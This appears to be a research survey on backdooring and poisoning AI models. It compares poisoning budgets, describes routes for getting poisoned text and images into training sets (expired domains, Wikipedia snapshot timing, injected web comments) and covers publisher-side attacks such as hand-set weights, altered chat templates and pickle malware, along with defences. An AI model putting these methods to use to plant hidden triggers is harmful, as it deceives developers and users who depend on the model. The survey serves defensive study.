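The averages hide large differences between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the final success rate was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. The effect of size is more convincing, since success rose with size for both triggers. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of data can't explain the trend. After post-training, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and models trained on clean data never did.

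Smaller budgets gave much weaker results, and Hu and colleagues could do only one run of each. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, a rate of 0.0005%. With 50,000 documents, a rate of 0.01%, it worked on only 0.8%, a reversal they attribute to noise. On a single attempt, the backdoor from 2,500 documents worked 0.07% of the time.

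Five other runs, covering all three model sizes, used 250 documents. In these runs, the agent never issued the command after any stage of post-training. With 2,500 documents and the natural trigger, the two smaller models also did not issue the command after the final stage.

One comparison in these runs hints that clean text dilutes the poison. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. Larger models were otherwise more vulnerable, so the extra clean text might explain the drop. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment, with about ten times as many poisoned documents. With this much variation and one run per setting, it is unclear whether this payload requires a fixed number of poisoned documents,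 a fixed share of the training data, or something in between.

### The same budgets in tokens

Poisoning with 250 documents worked every time in the gibberish experiments but never in those of Hu and colleagues, partly because the documents differed in length. The poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, or about 50,000 in total, less than an eighth of the 420,000 in the gibberish experiments.

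| Experiment | Payload | Clean corpus | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 260 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Before post-training | Worked |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | Gibberish | 100 billion | Not stated | 1 million | 0.001% | After | Worked |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, natural path | Command | 100 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | After | 0% |
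| Same, rare string | Command | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | After | 1.4% |
| Same, rare string | Command | 100 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | After | 0.8% |
| Same, natural path | Command | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | After | 92.7% |

Length can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained slightly more poisoned text than the gibberish attack needed, but their backdoor barely worked.

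The studies also tested their models at different stages of training. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor on pretrained models and did not check whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller test, they took the Pythia model that switched to German and trained it on examples of answering German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly targeted the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't do the same on purpose.

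Post-training doesn't explain the gap either. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived post-training when planted with a million poisoned tokens, while the command backdoor with the rare string worked on 0.8% of prompts when planted with ten million. The most likely remaining cause is the payload. Running the attacker's command requires the model to reproduce a particular string, in a conversation format it never saw alongside the poison, whereas producing gibberish only requires it to stop writing sensible text. The studies also used different architectures, triggers and styles of poison, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the payload.

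The two results are therefore compatible. Souly and colleagues showed that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple payload hardly grows with the size of the dataset, but not that 250 documents are enough for every payload. They listed backdoors in agents among the open questions.

It is also unclear whether an attacker should count documents or tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned web page is included could make that page bigger, which suggests that tokens are the better unit. But if a model needs many separate updates on poisoned data, one enormous page may work less well than the same text spread across many pages. Neither study varied document length while keeping the total number of tokens fixed.

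### What remains unknown about frontier models

No public experiment has tested how many documents it would take to backdoor a frontier model. The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas developers now train on trillions. If 420,000 tokens were still enough in a corpus of 10 trillion, the poison would make up 0.000004% of the text, about one fortieth of the lowest share at which the gibberish attack worked. The trend in the existing results suggests that they would be enough.

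There is even less evidence for harmful payloads. The command backdoor has appeared only in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size in their experiments. This assumes the attacker can still poison 0.1% of the training data, which would mean writing 10 billion tokens for a corpus of 10 trillion. Their small-budget runs are too few and too noisy to show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough. They also planted a fixed command, and have not shown that an adaptive payload, such as one that inserts subtle flaws into whatever code an agent is editing, would survive as well.

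Commercial training also includes steps that these experiments left out. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. An attacker would also have to get documents into the corpus and past its filters, whereas the experimenters put theirs in directly.

AI developers could measure much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end.

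## Can outsiders get poisoned text and images into training sets?

An attacker's access to the training set is a separate assumption from their budget. Someone could write 250 poisoned documents in a week and still have no way to make a developer train on them. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of reaching the finished training set, an attacker who needs $k$ poisoned documents must make about $k/p$ attempts. Depending on the route, $p$ can be close to one or nearer one in a thousand.

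In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a large literature on poisoning assumed attackers could get poisoned data into training sets. They worked out two ways to do this and what each would cost, but did not tamper with any public dataset.

### Buying expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. Maintainers publish addresses instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The pictures can change after the list is published. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anybody can buy the name and serve new pictures at the old addresses.

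At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

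The attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, though being able to choose which addresses to buy partly makes up for this. For example, someone attacking a sign classifier could buy addresses with the caption "80 km/h sign" and serve pictures of stickered stop signs there. Carlini and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks worked on a particular picture, and neither had a trigger that an attacker could add to other pictures.

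To defend against this, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The downloader then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six datasets adopted this defence after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool added an option to check the hashes. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

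Rejecting images whose hashes have changed also discards a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A downloader that rejected every mismatch would lose 1.8 million images, probably almost all of them harmless, since websites often resize and re-encode pictures.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

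Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots that its operator, Wikimedia, publishes on a schedule. Vandalism on the live site is usually removed within minutes or hours, but any snapshot taken before then will contain it permanently.

The snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking nearly a day for the English edition. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

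$$t_i\;\approx\;t_0+\big(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}}\big)$$

Here $t_0$ is the new snapshot's start time, which Wikimedia publishes live. If the program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next. Most of these predictions were right to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined them with 18 months of records on how fast editors undo bad edits, and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

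If 6.5% of malicious edits end up in a snapshot, getting 250 poisoned articles into it would take about 3,800 such edits within a day or so. The estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its blocking of vandals. A small number of edits to obscure articles is more plausible.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would catch most of them. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

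### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could poison that text by using a program to post comments under articles and blog posts. The attacker doesn't own the pages and doesn't know which ones a developer will use.

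The researchers scanned 181,857 archived pages for comment systems. On pages with comments, they replaced existing ones with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the pages through the steps a developer would use. Each share in the table is a fraction of what passed the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
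| The page passes rule-based filters, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes a filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the overall probability is

$$p\;=\;0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\;\approx\;0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. If an attacker needs 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, that comes to $250/0.0013$, or roughly 190,000 attempted pages. Most attempts would end at once because the page has nowhere to comment. Only about 6,300 of the pages would have a comment system, and a program could find those in advance.

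This figure may well be too low. Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment system, but in a separate tally only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts. Spam filters and moderators would remove some comments, and a crawler might not return to a page after the attacker had posted on it. The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words. At that length, 250 of them contain perhaps 12,500 tokens, about 3% of the poisoned text in the gibberish experiments. Longer comments might make up the difference, but moderators might notice them more easily.

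However, the attacker in this estimate picks pages blindly. The makers of open corpora publish their sources and filtering tools, so a real attacker could target pages like those that got through before. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much this would help. They had a language model reword the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival hardly improved. The filters judge whole pages, so the wording of one comment probably makes little difference.

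Advertisements turned out not to work as a route into training sets, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, none contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty placeholders because the archive stores a page before its scripts run and the advertisement loads. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. The little readable text came from the advertising platforms rather than from advertisers.

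### When a developer rewrites its data

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned text survives this step by having GPT-4o mini rewrite pages that contained four kinds of injected text. Random characters following a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and an instruction repeated word for word after a trigger survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but their triggers survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

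Rewriting therefore seems to hurt backdoors much more than propaganda, at least when the trigger is a meaningless string. A paraphrase would be more likely to keep a trigger such as a company's name, but this experiment didn't test that kind of trigger.

Developers could also remove comments before extracting a page's text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive copies of a page to see which text is new. Graf and colleagues suggest all three. Removing comments would be the simplest, but the training data would lose some ordinary conversation.

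### Did the poison change the models?

Graf and colleagues also mixed poison of this kind directly into training data and trained models on it. The poison favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger, so it planted a bias rather than a backdoor. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring Boeing than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

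| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Clean instruction tuning removed more of the bias from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the largest model's bias was 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after instruction tuning. Poison without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which is harder to filter out, left almost no bias in the two largest models.

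Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their agent study, where larger models were more likely to run the attacker's command after post-training. The amount of poison can't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data, so at a fixed poisoning rate their largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it retained less of the poison's effect. Hu and colleagues' generous scoring, which counts the best of 32 attempts, doesn't explain it either, because success on a single attempt also rose with model size.

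The trigger is a more likely explanation. The clean post-training data never contained the trigger for the command backdoor, so training on it was unlikely to change that behaviour. A bias towards Boeing doesn't depend on a trigger, so instruction tuning can affect it by changing how the model answers questions in general. Larger models may also learn more from the same instruction data and move further from what they learned in pretraining.

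The variety of the poison may matter too. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 handwritten examples for each pair of companies, so each example probably appeared tens of thousands of times in the largest model's training data. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in dozens of styles. Varied text might teach a rule that carries over better to a new conversation format. Still, the bias in Graf and colleagues' pretrained models extended to comparisons that were not in the training data.

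The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The two studies' model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and in the table above the effect rises slightly at the top of that range. Zhang and colleagues had already planted both kinds of poison in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The preference they planted without a trigger survived post-training, as did two of their three backdoors. None of those backdoors made a model run a command, though, so it is still unclear why the two later studies disagree.

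### Code, paid work and model-written data

Public code is another route into training sets, because anyone can publish a repository. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were git commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes), changelogs or manual pages, which would not stand out in a repository. However, the researchers mixed them into ordinary web text and did not test whether a developer selecting code for training would include them.

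A developer intends to train on the examples it commissions from a paid annotator, but one person can write only so many, and they are traceable to that person. On a large project, one worker would struggle to reach the 5% of comparisons that Rando and Tramèr's attack needed. Anyone can submit prompts and ratings in bulk as a user, but an outsider can't tell which ones, if any, the developer will use.

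A developer who post-trains a model on public datasets is trusting whoever published them. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually private and safe, but their own post-training used public datasets, including Anthropic's collection of human preferences. Data written by a language model carries a similar risk. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, such data passed a preference on to models trained on it, and filters missed it. An outsider could therefore publish a useful-looking dataset of model answers and wait for somebody to train on it.

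### Documented attempts

People have already tried to influence AI systems by publishing large amounts of text. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 sites and copies all its content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, cites investigations that counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that the network's apparent main purpose was to flood training data.

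Some of this material has reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found that the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. But DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned these pages, because most were newer than the training data of the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

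It could test older propaganda on that model by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, had mostly kept its text out by accident, because its pages needed scripts to display the text and Common Crawl had stored them without it.

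There is less evidence that the Pravda network has changed what chatbots tell people. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A small audit the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that they did so in 5% of 416 answers. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost only when asked obscure questions that reliable outlets had not covered, which the audit attributes to gaps in information rather than manipulation. The chatbots could search the web, so these results don't show whether the claims came from training data.

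Other campaigns seem to aim mainly at web search. In August 2026 an organisation calling itself the Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days, and most had titles that were questions someone might ask a chatbot about Israel. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) relays The Guardian's finding that a production company had registered the site in the United States as material distributed for the Israeli government. A chatbot that searches the web could cite such reports the day they appeared, long before any model had trained on them.

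Ordinary state media reach training data in far larger amounts without special effort. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. State media accounted for 0.19% of its English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages. The share of English state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% in mid-2025, largely because independent broadcasters had started blocking crawlers.

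In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The experiment did not dilute those documents with trillions of tokens of other text, as ordinary pretraining would.

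A few groups want to damage models instead of persuading their users. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to feed crawlers a stream of code containing deliberate errors. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and on a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which reached an AI search summary. The rabies case again involved search and not necessarily training.

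All of these cases were propaganda or sabotage, and none involved a trigger. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets. They found only one match, a domain speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every image request. A well-made backdoor would be much harder to spot than a propaganda site, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

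Propaganda is easier to filter than poisoned text because much of it comes from known websites. The developers of TildeOpen screen Russian-language data for state propaganda by topic, and refer to a list of restricted domains kept by Latvia's media regulator. Such a list would not catch poisoned text that an attacker posts as a comment on a travel blog.

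## What can the publisher of a pretrained model do?

The publisher of a pretrained model decides what goes into the weights and controls whatever comes with them, such as the code that loads the model and the template that formats a conversation. By contrast, someone who posts poisoned text on the web depends on a developer collecting it and no filter removing it.

The publisher loses this control when somebody downloads the model. The hired trainer in *BadNets* knew the customer's task, and the customer used the model as delivered. A publisher usually doesn't know what task a user will choose, what data they will train the model on next, or what other software they will use with it. For example, a backdoor that makes a network read stop signs as "80 km/h" achieves little if the user replaces the last layer and retrains the network to recognise birds.

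The attacker may be the model's original publisher or someone who downloads another publisher's model, alters it and uploads the copy, perhaps as an improved version. Re-uploading is cheap and easy. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 288,640 language models in October 2025. But a re-uploader usually lacks the original training data and has to persuade people to choose the copy. A defender can also compare the copy with the clean original. If the original publisher planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

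### Backdoors without the training data

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how a re-uploader could backdoor a model without its training data. The attacker selects a few neurons inside the network and computes a trigger that activates them strongly. To replace the missing data, the attacker makes images for each class by adjusting the pixels of arbitrary images until the network confidently assigns them to that class. The attacker then retrains the later layers on these images, both with the trigger, to add the backdoor, and without it, to preserve the network's normal answers. The attack requires the weights and some computing power. The attacker can choose the trigger's shape and position but not its exact pattern.

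Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did without retraining and set the weights directly. Their attacker needs a complete copy of the network and a small number of examples like those it was trained on, which may come from the internet. The attack exploits the fact that many neurons in a trained network contribute little to its answers:

1. The attacker switches off neurons one at a time and notes which ones the network can do without. About 100 examples are enough for this.
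2. Among these, the attacker picks the neurons whose activity differs most between clean and triggered inputs, and changes the weights leading into them until the two ranges of activity overlap by less than 1%.
3. The attacker strengthens the connections from these neurons to the target class.

In image networks, the attacker also replaces a few of the filters that scan the picture with filters that match the trigger.

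Hong and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success with 50 examples, while ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 for comparable success. Altering a small network took minutes, and altering the face-recognition network took about an hour. They had to adjust the trigger pattern as well as the weights for the larger networks.

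Setting weights by hand also helped the attacker evade defences designed for poisoned models. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, looks for a small pattern that sends almost every input to the same class. On the digit networks, a trigger of more than 12 by 12 pixels cut its detection rate to 10% or less, and the backdoor still worked over 98% of the time. A trigger that size covers nearly a fifth of a digit image, so it would be easy to notice. With an 8-by-8 trigger, the attacker could avoid detection entirely by accepting a lower success rate of 93%.

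Hong and colleagues compare a downloaded network to a compiled program from an untrusted supplier, which no automatic tool can guarantee to be free of hidden functions. They suggest instead asking the supplier to prove how it trained the model. Their networks were small image classifiers, and they did not test the method on language models.

### When the user trains the model further

Gu and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining on Swedish traffic signs in a weakened form, although they had made no attempt to prepare it for that. Kurita and colleagues (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed a backdoor for language models with the user's later training in mind. Let $L_P$ be the loss on the backdoor task and $L_{FT}$ the loss that the user will minimise. One small step of the user's training, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the backdoor loss by approximately

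$$\Delta L_P\;\approx\;-\,\eta\;\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}$$

The gradients $\nabla L_P$ and $\nabla L_{FT}$ are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the user's training makes the backdoor stronger. If they point in opposing directions, it wears the backdoor away. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for conflict between them and minimises

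$$L_P\;+\;\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;-\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To calculate it, the attacker needs some idea of $L_{FT}$, and so of the user's task and data. The attack also replaces the model's internal representation of the trigger word with one typical of words that go with the target label.

Kurita and colleagues compared an attacker who has the user's dataset with one who has only a stand-in for it, such as restaurant reviews in place of film reviews. The comparison includes a weakened version of the attack that did its two steps in the wrong order. In that version, the trigger worked 34.9% of the time with the user's own data and between 25.7% and 38.0% with three stand-ins, so having the exact dataset gave little advantage. But the stand-ins were all reviews labelled as positive or negative, so the attacker still knew the task.

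They also used company names as triggers for positive ratings, so anyone who writes about the company activates the backdoor.

Today's language models can do many tasks without further training, so the publisher has less need to guess. Even when users do train them, the backdoor often remains. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three open models and then fine-tuned them on clean examples of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three triggers. The last column is for Locphylax, their own removal method.

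| Model | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

The average for Mistral combines results that varied widely by trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a one-word trigger worked only 1.6% of the time, but a long trigger still worked every time.

The Locphylax defense adds more backdoors to the suspect model. The defender trains the model to give a fixed, harmless answer to two new triggers, and Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's unknown trigger then tended to produce that answer too. The defender next trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers, which also removes most of the unknown backdoor's effect. The defender needs clean examples of the task but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or payload.

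Further training can also help the attacker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to particular speakers, cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the user's fine-tuning triggers the backdoor. A user who tests such a model only before fine-tuning it would not see the planted behaviour.

### Slanted answers on a chosen topic

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers a model builder who wants to influence public opinion on a topic. In some of the attacks, the topic is the trigger, so users activate the backdoor by asking about it. The builder fine-tunes an existing model and shares the result on a site such as Hugging Face. Nobody else sees the training data, so the builder can poison all of it. The user may test the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and may try to remove any backdoor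 as a precaution, without knowing the trigger.

Researchers planted biases about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden in Llama 2 7B Chat by poisoning between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data. Another language model rated the answers from 0 (no negativity) to 1 (extreme negativity). The original model scored 0.13. The most effective method overall used biased answers written by GPT-4, which raised the average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when GPT-4 attached the biased text to an ordinary answer. The MMLU score stayed at 46%.

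The highest single score, 0.61 for answers about Biden, came from a different training method that cut the model's MMLU score to 21%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A user who ran MMLU would have rejected that model. Attacks that relied on particular trigger words produced a weaker negative bias, averaging about 0.2.

Making the model more favourable to a topic hardly worked, and no attack got the score below 0.10. Das and colleagues point out that the model was already fairly positive, and that it assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones. The rating scale may also hide some of the effect, because a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one can both score close to 0.

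They tried two defences. CROW trains the model further so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It lowered MMLU scores substantially and left much of the negative bias from the GPT-4 answers in place. CleanGen uses a clean reference model to check each word as the suspect model writes it, and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. This removed more of the bias with little or no loss on MMLU, but the user has to run two models at once. In these experiments, the reference was the model the attacker had started from. Someone worried that the original publisher planted the backdoor would have to find a different reference.

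### Altering only the chat template

A chat model comes with a chat template, a short script that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user, the model and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which models usually prioritize over what the user writes. The attacker in *BadTemplate* changes only the template, not the weights, and so needs no training data or GPUs. The altered template adds a sentence to the system prompt that instructs the model to give a certain answer whenever the trigger appears. The user doesn't see this sentence during the conversation.

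Wang and colleagues tested this on five text classification tasks. With a one-word trigger, the backdoor worked on Llama 3.1 70B between 93.9% and 100% of the time on four tasks, but only 35.6% on Amazon product reviews. It failed on film reviews with the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini. The rate there was 47%, while a perfect classifier without a backdoor would score 50% because half of the test reviews already belonged to the target category.

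The attack was more reliable on commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the attacker's answer at least 99.8% of the time on every task. Wang and colleagues couldn't change these models' templates, so they put the same instruction in the system prompt. They attribute the higher reliability to the commercial models' greater ability to follow instructions, which suggests that better models will be easier to attack this way.

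Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually changed little, with some exceptions. Mistral Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77% to 52%, about the same as random guessing.

Hugging Face's automatic checks did not detect the altered templates. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about each of 40 altered templates five times, and it flagged only five of the templates at least once. A person who opens the file has a better chance of noticing the change, because the added sentence is in plain English. Someone who suspects a re-uploaded model can also replace its template with the original publisher's.

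### Malicious code in model files

A model download can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker who tampers with the code hides a program in the model's files, and loading the model can run it. The program can steal files or give the attacker control of the computer, whatever the model is for and even if no one sends it an input. A backdoor in the weights can change only the model's outputs. It does further damage if other software acts on those outputs, for example by running commands that an agent writes.

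In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. One contained code that connected the user's computer to an outside machine and let that machine control it. The code was in a file in Python's pickle format, which can store instructions for Python to run as well as data. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and their labels, which prevents this attack, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

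Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models on its Foundry platform. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they can't find a backdoor in the weights, which contain no code.

### Checking where a model came from

A publisher can digitally sign a hash of a model's files. If anyone later changes even one weight, the downloader's signature check will fail.

Signing protects against someone who alters a model and passes it off as the original. The signature has to cover the template, loading code and settings as well as the weights, or an attack like *BadTemplate* would go unnoticed. Signing doesn't help against a dishonest publisher, who can validly sign a backdoored model, or against a re-uploader who openly offers a modified version and signs it.

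Users can learn more about a model from its provenance, the record of the base model, data and code used to make it. Somebody who unknowingly fine-tunes a backdoored checkpoint may pass the backdoor on, so the record has to cover every earlier model too. Users also have to trust the people who wrote the record, unless those people can prove how they trained the model. Such proofs are still too slow for large models.

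### Scanning for a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for language models with downloadable weights. It requires the model's files but no clean reference model, no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them:

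1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs as possible triggers.
3. It places each candidate before ordinary questions and measures whether the output becomes more predictable, whether it differs from the normal answer, and whether the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the question.
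4. It flags the model if one of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. On a site with 288,640 language models, even a 1% rate would mean nearly 2,900 false alarms.

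Microsoft trained all but two of the backdoored models itself, and all of them learned the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If a publisher set the weights by hand, the model would have no such examples to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, and that they concentrated on triggers with fixed wording.

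A trigger defined by meaning seems harder for this scanner. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence of them. In their own method, the defender takes a public model they believe is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and examines the prompts where the models' activity differs most.

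In one example, the trigger was an expression of obsessive love for Harry Potter, and prompts merely related to the books also stood out. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the method from 0 to 1 on how well its ten highest-ranked groups of prompts pointed to the backdoor. It scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 for a random ranking. However, they had added a few trigger-related groups to the test set by hand, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. The method would do worse for a defender whose prompts included nothing close to the trigger.

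Knowing the payload doesn't necessarily make the trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to find a trigger defined by meaning. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A defender who has the clean original model can search for what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. Harmless fine-tuning also produces large responses to many tokens, so the method compares each response with those from about five clean fine-tunes of the same original. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

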